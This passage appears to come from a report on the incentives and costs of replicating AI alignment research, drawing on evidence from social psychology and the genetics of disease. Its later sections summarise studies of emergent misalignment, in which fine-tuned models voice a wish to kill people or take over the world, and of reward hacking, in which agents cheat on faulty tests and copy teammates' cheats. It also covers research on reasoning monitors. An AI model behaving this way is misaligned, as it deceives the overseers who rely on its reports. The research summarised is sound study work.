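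A scaled-down replication provides weaker evidence than a full-scale one, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a claim about a large model has an even chance of being true. A full-scale replication succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. A scaled-down replication succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false.

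| Test | Probability that the claim is true after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full-scale replication | 95% | 10% |
| Scaled-down replication | 75% | 33% |

The scaled-down test is still worth running if it costs a thousandth as much as the full-scale test. But it would be a poor basis for an all-or-nothing decision about credit, because a claim that fails it still has a one-in-three chance of being true.

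Accepting scaled-down replications would nevertheless change the incentives considerably. In the earlier example, the researcher with 1,000 GPU-hours could expect 0.036 units of credit from a large run. If agents tried a scaled-down version of 80 per cent of large runs, 60 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and the results arrived as quickly as for small projects, the expected credit would rise to 0.456 units. Small projects would still earn about 117 times as much credit from the same compute, but that is close to the 100 to 1 ratio without any replication rule.

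Credit for scaled-down replications would reward large runs whose results also appear in small ones. Researchers would usually earn nothing for a claim that holds only at large scale, because it would fail the scaled-down test, yet such claims are often the reason to pay for a large run. How many alignment findings hold only at large scale depends on how well results from small models transfer to large ones.

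### Cheaper labour and the price of compute

The human projects spent much of their effort on work that agents could do in computational fields. In *RECLAIM*, the agent plans the experiment, installs the software, resolves version conflicts, fixes bugs and manages its own graphics processors. If this work became cheap, many claims like those in the 181 papers that were feasible to replicate but had no team to do it could be tested.

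Falck and colleagues estimate that the papers accepted at three big machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 figure-replication tasks a year. Within Replica's limits, one attempt at each would take about 5,100 GPU-hours, not counting the resources needed to run the agents and judges. That many GPU-hours would cover only five full repeats of the 1,000-hour run in the invented example.

Cheaper labour also lowers the cost of replicating large runs, but by a smaller proportion than the cost of replicating small projects. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and a week of a researcher's time costs $2,000. Replicating a small project takes 10 GPU-hours and one week of work, and replicating a large run takes 1,000 GPU-hours and four weeks. Suppose also that agents can do the same work for 5 per cent of the labour cost.

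| Replication | Cost with human labour | Cost with agents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small project | $2,030 | $130 | 94% |
| Large run | $11,000 | $3,400 | 69% |

Both replications become cheaper, and someone who would not have spent $11,000 to test the large run might spend $3,400. But the large replication now costs 26 times as much as the small one, up from about 5 times. A funder who wants to confirm as many claims as possible with a fixed replication budget would have more reason than before to choose small replications.

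Agents would remove most of the cost of rerunning a large study that needed months of careful programming but little computing time. They would help least with long training runs, where nearly all the money goes on compute, and with studies of models that outsiders cannot access.

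## What changed in social psychology when evidence standards rose

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the field's leading journal, published nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem appeared to show that people could sense events before they happened. The paper met the usual standards, with statistically significant results in eight of the nine experiments. *Changing Practices and Priorities in Social Psychological Research Methods and Reporting* (Giner-Sorolla, 2025) recounts that the paper led psychologists to question those standards, and that journals tightened them over the following years. For example, editors began to ask for greater statistical power, which usually means more participants.

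The rise in social psychology's evidence standards is the closest thing to a natural test of the worry about cheap claims. A study with twice as many participants costs roughly twice as much, so researchers had to either publish less or find data that cost less per participant.

### The prediction and the case against it

Finkel, Eastwick and Reis (2016), in *Replicability and Other Features of a High-Quality Science*, predicted that demands for very large samples would push researchers towards cheaper, easily available data, such as data from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They expected studies that needed expensive, slow or hard-to-reach data to become rarer.

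They list seven features of good science:

- **Discovery:** researchers find support for new hypotheses.
- **Replicability:** the results appear again in other random samples.
- **Internal validity:** the study justifies its conclusion about cause and effect.
- **External validity:** the conclusion holds for other people, places and times.
- **Construct validity:** the procedures match the concepts they are supposed to represent.
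- **Consequentiality:** the findings matter for theory, for other sciences or in practice.
- **Cumulativeness:** findings from different studies fit together.

Finkel and colleagues thought that the reforms had concentrated on replicability, and money spent on one feature of research is not available for others. For example, the journal *Psychological Science* gave badges for open data, open materials and registering a study's plan in advance, but none for recruiting participants outside rich Western countries. Finkel and colleagues feared that unrewarded practices would decline, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. They also argued that a study can be valuable even if it cannot be repeated, such as a test of Einstein's theory of gravity during a solar eclipse or a survey of people's stress in the days after 11 September 2001.

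LeBel, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Falsifiability Is Not Optional*, reply that the other features depend on replicability. If an effect doesn't exist, nobody can discover its causes or find out where else it occurs. It would make no sense, for example, to refine the concept of precognition before checking that precognition happens. They add that readers can often spot a flaw in a study's design but can't easily tell whether its result would replicate. Their argument is convincing for laboratory experiments that others can repeat, but it gives little guidance on how much credit an eclipse study deserves.

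### A dispute about sample sizes

The two groups also disagreed about how to use a limited supply of participants. In an earlier paper, LeBel, Campbell and Loving calculated how many participants replicators need for each true effect that original researchers find. They assumed that one hypothesis in ten is true and that replicators test every significant result twice. Replicators need about 1,740 participants per true effect if the original studies have 25 per cent power, but about 920 if the studies have 95 per cent power, because replicators test fewer false positives for each true effect. LeBel, Campbell and Loving concluded that larger samples make the whole field more efficient.

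Finkel and colleagues pointed out that this calculation left out the participants in the original studies. Applying the same assumptions at three levels of power shows that including those participants changes the conclusion.

| Power of original studies | Participants in each original study | Original participants per true discovery | Replication participants per true discovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
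| 10% | 12 | 1,200 | 3,420 | 4,620 |
| 50% | 93 | 1,860 | 1,180 | 3,040 |
| 95% | 311 | 3,270 | 920 | 4,190 |

Original researchers use the fewest resources per true effect found when they run many low-powered studies, while replicators use the fewest when the original studies have high power. The combined total is lowest when the original studies have moderate power. Finkel and colleagues found this U-shape in all eight combinations of effect size and prior plausibility that they tried. They didn't recommend moderate power in practice, partly because the calculation doesn't penalize missing a real effect.

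LeBel and colleagues objected that this version gives replicators as many participants as they need, however many weak results they have to check. Their new model assumes that one hypothesis in five is true, limits replication to 5, 10 or 20 per cent of all participants, and counts only the true effects that replicators confirm. With the 5 per cent limit, replicators can test 19 per cent of positive results when original studies have 50 per cent power, and 27 per cent when they have 80 per cent. Studies with 80 per cent power need fewer participants per confirmed discovery and produce a more reliable literature, in which 83 per cent of positive findings are true, compared with 74 per cent for studies with 50 per cent power.

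This model is the more realistic one for psychology as it was, since replications were rare. But LeBel and colleagues found diminishing returns from extra statistical power when a field devoted as much as 20 per cent of its resources to direct replication, a share they considered unrealistically large. A strict replication rule could easily raise the share that high, and the model in which replicators test every positive result would then be more realistic.

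Both models count all participants equally, whether they spend two hours in a laboratory or five minutes on a survey at home, so neither model can show whether researchers would replace one kind of participant with the other.

### What researchers published before and after

Sassenberg and Ditrich (2019), in *Research in Social Psychology Changed Between 2011 and 2016*, looked for this replacement in 1,300 studies from 466 articles. The articles came from four leading journals:

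- *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*
- *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*
- *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*
- *Social Psychological and Personality Science*

The journals introduced their new requirements between 2012 and 2015, so the comparison is between 2009 and 2011 (before) and 2016 and 2018 (after). Five students who didn't know the hypotheses classified the studies. They counted a study as online if researchers had collected all its data online. A study counted as relying only on self-report if it had no measure of behaviour, response time, memory, performance or physiology, and no coding of written material.

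| Year | Studies | Mean participants per study | Online | Only self-report | Studies per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 167 | 117 | 6.0% | 46.1% | 2.22 |
| 2011 | 448 | 120 | 11.4% | 38.8% | 2.55 |
| 2016 | 460 | 179 | 43.9% | 58.5% | 3.15 |
| 2018 | 225 | 195 | 49.8% | 68.0% | 3.48 |

The figures for 2009 and 2018 cover only the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* and *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. To keep a few huge studies from distorting the means, Sassenberg and Ditrich counted any sample above 500 as 500.

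Researchers didn't offset larger samples by putting fewer studies in each article. Multiplying the average sample size by the average number of studies per article gives about 260 participants for a typical article in 2009 and 680 in 2018. Growing demand for multi-study articles therefore increased the number of participants an article needed, in addition to the increase from demand for statistical power. Studies with larger samples were also more likely to be online (a correlation of 0.36) and to rely only on self-report (0.22).

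Between 2011 and 2016, the share of studies using only self-report rose in three of the journals but not in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. That journal's guidelines didn't explicitly stress statistical power until 2016, too late to affect the articles it published that year. By 2018, most of the differences between it and the other journal sampled that year had disappeared. This timing is the best evidence that the journals' policies made a difference, but it comes from one journal, and Sassenberg and Ditrich suggested the explanation after seeing the results.

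Finkel and colleagues published their prediction in 2016, when much of the change had already happened, so only the comparison between 2016 and 2018 tests it as a forecast. In the two journals with data for both years, reliance on self-report rose significantly, but the increase in online studies was small enough to be due to chance.

### The longer decline in observing behaviour

Psychologists had been moving away from observing behaviour for decades. Baumeister, Vohs and Funder (2007) had already complained in *Psychology as the Science of Self-Reports and Finger Movements* that questionnaires and imagined scenarios were replacing direct observation. Doliński (2018), in *Is Psychology Still a Science of Behaviour?*, reports their estimate that about 80 per cent of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* studied behaviour in 1976, about a third of that share did in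 1986, and only slightly above 10 per cent did in 2006.

Doliński then reviewed the journal's issues from the second half of 2017 and found that 18 of 290 studies, or 6 per cent, measured behaviour. Only one of the 18, a study of pre-school children's play, involved more than sitting and moving one's fingers. Simon and Wilder compared all the empirical articles the same journal published in 1982 and 2016. They also found that the later articles used more self-report and less observation, and that online participant pools had replaced students in laboratories.

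Most of this decline happened before anyone tightened the standards, so the reforms can't have caused it. Doliński attributes it largely to psychologists' growing interest in thoughts and mental mechanisms. Teigen (2018), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Finger Movements*, finds it more plausible that observation declined because questionnaire data are easy to collect and researchers are under pressure to publish. If so, low-effort methods were already spreading under the old incentives, and the demand for statistical power gave researchers another reason to use them. Another commentary, *The Task of Social Psychology Is to Explain Behavior* (2018), questions whether observation declined at all, and argues that direct observation isn't essential because researchers can infer behaviour from its outcomes and traces.

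Whether the decline does harm depends on the research question. Doliński describes an experiment by Tomasz Grzyb on how people react when a passenger on a train tries to steal from a woman who has left the compartment. Lone witnesses intervened far more often than people who witnessed the theft with others. When Grzyb described the scene to participants and asked what they would do, the number of witnesses made no difference to their answers. Results from a survey that used this description might replicate every time and still misrepresent how people behave.

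### How much the new standards explain

The journals asked for statistical power but only invited replications. Giner-Sorolla searched the same four journals for articles from 2018 to early 2024 whose titles identified them as replications and found 37, although each journal had published at least 766 articles. So the move to cheaper methods can't have been an attempt to make claims attractive to replicators. If cost was the reason, researchers were responding to the cost of their own studies. A replication rule would add the cost of someone else repeating the study, giving researchers a stronger reason to prefer online surveys.

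The attempt probability also seems to have been low, since few researchers took up the journals' invitation to replicate. Giner-Sorolla suggests that researchers may prefer developing their own ideas to checking other people's.

The spread of online panels could explain much of the change even if standards had not risen. In the more influential social science journals, the number of papers using Mechanical Turk rose from fewer than 50 in 2011 to more than 500 in 2015. In the first half of 2015, over 40 per cent of articles in two of the journals that Sassenberg and Ditrich studied included at least one Mechanical Turk study (Kay, 2025). Participants this cheap would have attracted researchers under the old standards too. Cheap panels may even have encouraged editors to ask for larger samples, because authors could now provide them.

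Sassenberg and Ditrich acknowledge that greater availability and acceptance of online research may explain part of the increase. They also suggest that failed replications may have made researchers distrust behavioural measures. If so, some of the move to self-report would be a reasonable response to evidence rather than a way to save money. They could not separate these causes because they had no comparison group of journals where researchers had the same access to online panels but faced no new demands for statistical power.

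Researchers can meet a demand for statistical power without using surveys. Giner-Sorolla notes that they can raise power by using more reliable measures or stronger manipulations, or by testing each person under several conditions. These methods take more thought or more time with each participant. Anderson, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The MTurkification of Social and Personality Psychology*, compare the field to an evolutionary competition that favors studies researchers can run easily and in large numbers. Such studies can also produce less reliable data, and Kay concludes that data from Mechanical Turk cannot be trusted.

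### Evidence since 2018

Samples have continued to grow. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) analysed 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. Bogdan's article for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, reports that the median sample in social psychology was about 80 to 100 people for much of the decade to 2014 and has since reached about 250. Cognitive, developmental and clinical psychologists, who often pay more to recruit each participant, have increased their samples by 50 to 100 per cent over a decade. Bogdan didn't count online studies or measures of behaviour, so these figures don't show whether the change in methods has continued.

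Higher standards haven't driven expensive research out of social psychology. Articles with strong statistical results now appear more often in top journals and receive more citations, but researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the statistically weakest results. Bogdan estimates from the articles' wording that about two-thirds of this tendency arises because those universities prefer laborious, expensive and subtle topics. Their researchers can evidently still build careers on such work, presumably because the universities value more than statistical strength. A strict replication rule would remove much of that protection if it governed hiring and promotion as well as publication.

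## How an early confirmed success narrows later search

Researchers have a reason to crowd into work that takes fewer resources, and they may also crowd around a result that has already succeeded. Once a replication confirms that a method gives a decent improvement, building on it is safer than trying something unknown. But if all researchers build on that method, they won't find out whether a better one exists.

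The working paper *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024, revised June 2025) analyses this kind of crowding with a model, a laboratory experiment and a study of genetics.

### The model

Several agents choose among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each value is, but not the value of any particular project. In each of two periods, they choose in turn, seeing which projects earlier agents picked but not what those projects are worth. After each period, everyone learns the value of each chosen project. In the second period, an agent can pick one of these known projects or try a new one.

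Each agent earns the combined value of its two choices, and any number of agents can choose the same project without reducing its value. When an agent explores an unknown project, that agent alone gives up the safe payoff from a known one, but all agents can use what it learns.

Suppose there are five agents and five projects. Each project has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 30 per cent chance of being worth 3 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 10, so an unknown project is worth 1.9 on average.

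If nobody knows anything at the start, all the projects look alike and the agents lose nothing by spreading out. They try all five in the first period and move to the best one in the second. The chance that at least one project is worth 10 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Each agent expects 1.9 in the first period and 5.6, the average value of the best of the five, in the second, for a total of about 7.5.

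Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 3. An agent who chooses it twice earns 6. An agent who explores first expects to earn 1.9 in the first period. In the second, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of earning 10 and otherwise returns to the known project and earns 3. The second period is therefore worth 3.7 on average, which brings the expected total to 5.6. Since this is less than 6, nobody explores.

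| Known at the start | First-period choices | Each agent expects | Chance that the group finds a project worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five projects | 7.5 | 41% |
| One project is worth 0 | The other four projects | 6.9 | 34% |
| One project is worth 3 | Only the known project | 6.0 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | Only the known project | 20.0 | 100% |

The group does better after learning that a project is worthless than after learning that one is fairly good. Crowding causes most of the fall from 41 per cent to zero. A small part occurs because a project worth 3 can't be the one worth 10, so even a full search of the other four would succeed only 34 per cent of the time.

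Each agent does better by not exploring, because one who explores gives up 1.1 in the first period and gains an average of 0.7 in the second. The other four would also gain an average of 0.7 each, without giving anything up, so each agent would like somebody else to explore. The group as a whole would gain 3.5 and give up 1.1.

With the other numbers unchanged, good news does this kind of harm only if the medium project is worth between 2.5 and about 4.3. Below that range, agents explore anyway. Above it, they still don't explore, but the safe payoff leaves them better off than if they had known nothing. Nobody has estimated the corresponding values for alignment research, so the model shows only that a confirmed success could hold the field back.

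### The laboratory experiment

To test the model, Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 180 people, mostly students, for an online game. Groups of five looked for gems hidden in five mountains over two periods, as in the model. Each mountain had a 60 per cent chance of hiding a topaz, a 20 per cent chance of a ruby and a 20 per cent chance of a diamond. In a typical round the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. In some rounds the players knew from the start what one mountain contained.

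Revealing a ruby lowered the group's earnings by about 5 per cent compared with revealing nothing. Players earned more in the first period, when they could take the ruby at once, but this gain was smaller than their loss in the second. In rounds that contained a diamond, groups with no information always found one, while groups that had seen a ruby found one 46 per cent of the time. The paper calls this a 56 per cent reduction, but the figure is a drop of 56 percentage points, adjusted for differences between sessions and rounds. Revealing a topaz made no clear difference.

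With these payoffs, the model predicts no exploration after a ruby, but the groups explored 45 per cent of the unknown mountains, compared with 83 per cent when they had no information. The most cautious quarter of the players were less likely to try an unknown mountain first, and the least cautious quarter were more likely to. So some people explore even when it isn't in their interest, and groups get stuck less completely than the model predicts.

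### The search for disease genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in genetics, where researchers search more than 19,000 human genes for the causes of diseases. In 1982 a study linked Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, to the gene APOA1. The link was moderate, but it drew attention away from other candidates, and researchers did not identify the true cause, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, early studies found only weak links. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although a similar number of papers had been written about each disease.

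For the systematic comparison, the team used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called the bottom 60 per cent of scores low, the next 30 per cent medium and the top 10 per cent high. They then compared diseases whose highest-scoring gene by 2000 was medium with diseases for which scientists had found only low-scoring genes by then.

The paper's introduction describes 3,864 diseases and reports that an early medium-value gene made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years. These estimates match the paper's results for diseases with more than 25 publications. The main analysis covers 4,760 diseases and finds smaller effects, about 11 points and 1.7 years. Across all diseases with more than five publications, the difference in the likelihood of a breakthrough was only 4 points, which could be due to chance. In all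 three analyses, researchers tried fewer new genes per paper after an early medium-value find.

Some diseases may have no high-value gene to discover, which could explain the delay. To check this, Hoelzemann and colleagues repeated the comparison using only diseases for which someone had found such a gene by 2019. The delay fell to about nine months and was no longer statistically significant, so the check does not rule out this explanation.

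They also used mouse genes to separate cause from coincidence. Many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to examine them first. For each disease, the team calculated what share of the genes with mouse counterparts were of medium value. A high share makes an early medium-value discovery more likely because those genes are convenient to study. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and it identifies a causal effect only if it influences the outcome solely through the early discovery.

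The instrumental-variable estimates are much larger, with breakthroughs 60 percentage points less likely and arriving 16 years later. But the comparison group includes diseases whose high-value gene was already known by 2000, which inflates the difference. Diseases with many medium-value genes among those shared with mice may also have fewer high-value genes to find. The direction of the effect agrees with the model, but these estimates aren't a reliable measure of its size.

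The most direct evidence of narrowing comes from following each disease over time. After scientists found the first medium-value gene for a disease, the number of new genes they tried per paper fell by 24 per cent of its average level. It had shown no sign of falling before then. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a better gene existed, but it can't show what scientists lost by narrowing their search.

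### How far the comparison with replication goes

A successful replication has much the same effect as revealing a project's value in the model, because everyone learns that a line of work is valuable. Under a strict replication rule, most of these public successes would probably be claims that are cheap to test, because those are the ones testers can afford. Researchers who followed them would then concentrate on cheap work even if they didn't consider cost themselves.

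The rule would also make exploring less attractive. In the worked example, an agent who explores expects to earn 0.4 less than one who stays with the known project. The gap grows to 1.35 if only half of the explorers find somebody to test their claims and the rest earn nothing in the first period, assuming everyone can still use what they found.

But the model doesn't include a replication rule. Its agents crowd around any reliable public result. Scientists who earn credit on publication can also crowd around unreliable ones, as they did with some of the cancer studies that Amgen failed to confirm. A replication requirement would have warned people away from those results, and some might have tried something new instead. Whether the rule narrows research overall depends on how many people it steers away from false results and how many it draws to true ones, and none of this evidence settles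 that.

The model also assumes that latecomers earn as much as the first to arrive. Under the rule, though, researchers need claims of their own to earn credit, so they would gain none by repeating a confirmed one. This competition weakens the effect. If only three agents can profit from the known project in the example, the other two explore, and the group has a 19 per cent chance of finding a project worth 10. If only one can profit, four explore and the chance rises to 34 per cent, the highest possible with the remaining projects.

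In the laboratory, when only three players could profit from each mountain, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings. It still cut the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this estimate was only marginally significant. When only one player could profit, the effect disappeared. In the genetics data, an early medium-value gene made breakthroughs 17 points less likely for the diseases with the fewest research leaders. For those with the most, the estimate was 4 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out a large effect.

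Science probably lies between these extremes. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects receive about 79 per cent as many citations as similar projects that reached the finding first. When researchers get this much credit for coming second, they have little reason to look elsewhere. But stronger competition may lead scientists to do worse work as they race to be first.

For AI agents, the strength of the effect would depend on how their operator rewards them. An operator that owns all five agents in the example would want four of them to explore, because that raises the average payoff from 6 to 7.5. But if it rewards each agent only for its own confirmed claims, each agent has the same reason to stay with the known project that a human researcher has. An operator can change that reward much more easily than a scientific community can change how it hires.

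### Scientists who use AI

Scientists who use AI tools already work on a slightly narrower range of topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations.

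To measure the range of topics, the team used another language model to represent each paper as a point in space, with similar papers close together. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to its furthest paper. This distance was 4.6 per cent smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers, and the pattern appeared in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred subfields.

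The cause seems to be different from the one in the gene study. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plentiful data and had almost no relation to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. Papers that built on an AI paper covered a range about 3 per cent wider than papers that built on other work. This is evidence that people search where data make searching easy, but not that each success narrows the work that follows it.

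Hao and colleagues suggest that overlapping work may help replication. That is a benefit, but if researchers got credit for replicated results, the same overlap would also attract more of them to crowded topics, where someone is more likely to test their claims.

The study can't establish that AI caused the narrowing, and it leaves out computer science and mathematics. Most of its data concern older machine-learning tools that people used for their own projects, so it provides little evidence about agents that choose what to study.

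### Agents that choose what to try

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked members of the original teams to grade the results. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and graphics processors.

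In the personas project, the agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. It tested the first method quickly, saw some basic positive results and dropped the other two after five hours. Its paper scored 2 out of 6, a clear rejection.

An early success seems to have cut the agent's search short. This was a failure of judgement that the incentives in the model don't explain. The agent had no rivals whose discoveries it could wait for, and it finished with more than half of its model budget unspent, so it could easily have explored further.

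In the other project, on detecting when a model's input data have changed, the agent narrowed its search after failures instead. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, each after small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. In a rerun of this project, GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes. Two research questions are too few to show how often agents stop exploring early. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers.

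Teams of agents that share their results also converge on the same approach. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents running on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 turn a small language model that had not been trained for chat into a general assistant. Within an hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. The few alternatives they tried scored lower, and they dropped them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the agents being copies of one model with the same starting assumptions. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers also converged on one training method for each problem.

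Convergence isn't always a loss. After 104 hours, the team's model scored 67.3 on the tests it was developed for, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the version the original developer trained. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reports a case with a better check on whether convergence led to a worse result. Two agents, built on models from different companies, shared a leaderboard while they looked for the best way to detect collisions in dashcam videos. They converged on one video model from six image and video models. Li then trained 172 randomly chosen designs, and the best of those used the same video model.

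Li could make this check because the agents chose from a fixed set of options and a typical run took under 20 minutes of processor time. Open-ended research has no fixed set of options, and 172 random training runs at large scale would be far too expensive.

Fujimura (2026) went further in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* and let an AI agent choose its own questions. The agent was told to apply a recent technology to a problem in society, using open data. It had to drop any question that relied on an AI's judgements if there were no public facts to check them against, and any technology it couldn't obtain. It wrote 77 candidate questions in five runs. Although the agent had no access to work from other runs, it listed the same satellite dataset in all five, and four of the five final papers used it.

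An AI reviewer reran the code for all five resulting drafts and gave each the top score of 5 for verifiability, but only 2 or 3 for novelty and 2 for generality. In one run, the agent dropped the second-highest-scoring question, about whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it couldn't get the software. Alignment questions about unreleased models would be dropped for the same reason.

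These agents had no confirmed earlier success to follow. They converged because they ran on the same model and had to meet the same requirements for open, checkable work. A replication rule would impose similar requirements, but five runs without a comparison group aren't enough to separate the effect of the requirements from that of the model.

Fujimura's development runs suggest that instructions can change what agents propose to study. While the instructions restricted them to computer science, agents kept proposing studies of topics such as caches and document retrieval. After Fujimura removed that restriction and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned society. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift.

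## What it costs to repeat different alignment experiments

Real alignment experiments vary more in scale than the invented example, which compared small projects of 10 GPU-hours with one large run of 1,000. Retesting some well-known results takes about an hour on one GPU, while retesting others requires training a new model from scratch or getting access to a company's private systems. Even a test that needs little compute becomes impossible if the company withdraws the model.

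### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it misbehave in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, by training it a little further on a small set of programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers to unrelated questions sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a goal of taking over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

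Retesting the claim takes little computing, because researchers can train a small add-on called an adapter instead of changing the model's own weights. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that one run takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100 or H200 graphics processor, although the largest models need several.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports the broadest replication. Schreiber and Goldstein used GPT-4o, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and 12 models whose weights anyone can download. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. On eight of the original questions, 7.5 per cent of answers from the copy trained on insecure code were misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent from the copy trained on secure code.

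Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned from both of the random starts that Schreiber and Goldstein tried, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Three others became misaligned from only one start. A replicator who picked one of the 12 at random would have had a one-in-six chance of consistent success, even though the claim about GPT-4o was right. All 12 models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, but that advice is much closer to their test questions about harm.

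Other cheap tests have also produced conflicting results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dickson in which well under 1 per cent of open models' answers were misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found the effect with small adapters in the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, but not in two smaller versions.

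Turner and colleagues (2025) built a version of the experiment for small models, using a minimal adapter, and reported that the model switched abruptly to misaligned behaviour during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, rebuilt this set-up with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. Training on the risky answers again produced a misaligned model, but the internal signs of an abrupt switch did not consistently appear alongside the change in behaviour.

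Rao and colleagues then alternated between risky and safe training. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky training had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

Researchers ran these tests because the original result was surprising and they could afford to, although credit did not depend on them. The tests narrowed the claim considerably, which is what supporters of a replication rule hope for.

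Even this experiment depends partly on access. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could see when misalignment appeared in the open models but not in GPT-4o. They could not test leading models from Anthropic or Google because neither company offered a fine-tuning service.

### Experiments through public interfaces

Researchers can study how a leading model behaves by sending it tasks through its developer's paid API. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, nearly all of them this way. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

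Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Most of these results concern one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

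Most of the experiments used 84 agents per condition, each limited to 20 actions such as reading a file or running the tests. Repeating a comparison of two conditions would therefore take 168 short sessions. Vaid doesn't report what the sessions cost, but a small research group could probably afford them. Vaid also recorded the design and predictions before each experiment, which makes it easier to judge whether a replication succeeded.

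According to Vaid, Hu and colleagues (2026) ranked models differently, finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Their study used different models and a different experimental set-up, so it does not directly test Vaid's ranking.

Outsiders can sometimes test a developer's claims this way. In 2025 Cheng and Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replicated a Google DeepMind study of whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. METR's *Notes* report evidence that this monitoring also works on other companies' models.

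### When the chance to replicate expires

Vaid used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. If OpenAI withdraws it, outsiders won't be able to repeat four-fifths of the work, however little it would have cost. Retesting the GPT-4o claim also requires OpenAI to keep offering the model and a way to fine-tune it.

Suppose independent teams try to replicate a certain kind of claim once every two years on average, at random times. If the model remains available for a year after publication, the chance of at least one attempt in that time is 39 per cent. If it remains available for only six months, the chance is 22 per cent. If anyone can download and keep the model, the chance reaches 86 per cent after four years and continues to rise.

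Under the strict rule, a claim can never earn credit if nobody replicates it before the model becomes unavailable. A claim that is only expensive to test becomes easier to test as computing gets cheaper.

Replicators could use the model's successor instead, but then they would be testing a different claim. If the result changed, they couldn't tell whether the original was wrong or the new model behaved differently. This would be a conceptual replication, which Nosek and colleagues warned against accepting as a substitute for a direct one.

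Researchers can still repeat experiments on a downloadable model after its developer withdraws it, since the developer can't recall every copy. This also creates a safety risk, because anyone with a copy can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards.

### Training a model from the beginning

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, looked for a safeguard that would survive such tampering. They removed text related to biological weapons from the data used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents, rejecting any that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178.

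The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on scientific papers about those topics, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

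Each training run took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100 processors. A $476,000 computing contract covered the project's pretraining runs. The table shows what different tests would cost, excluding labour, at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

| Test | GPU-hours | Computing cost |
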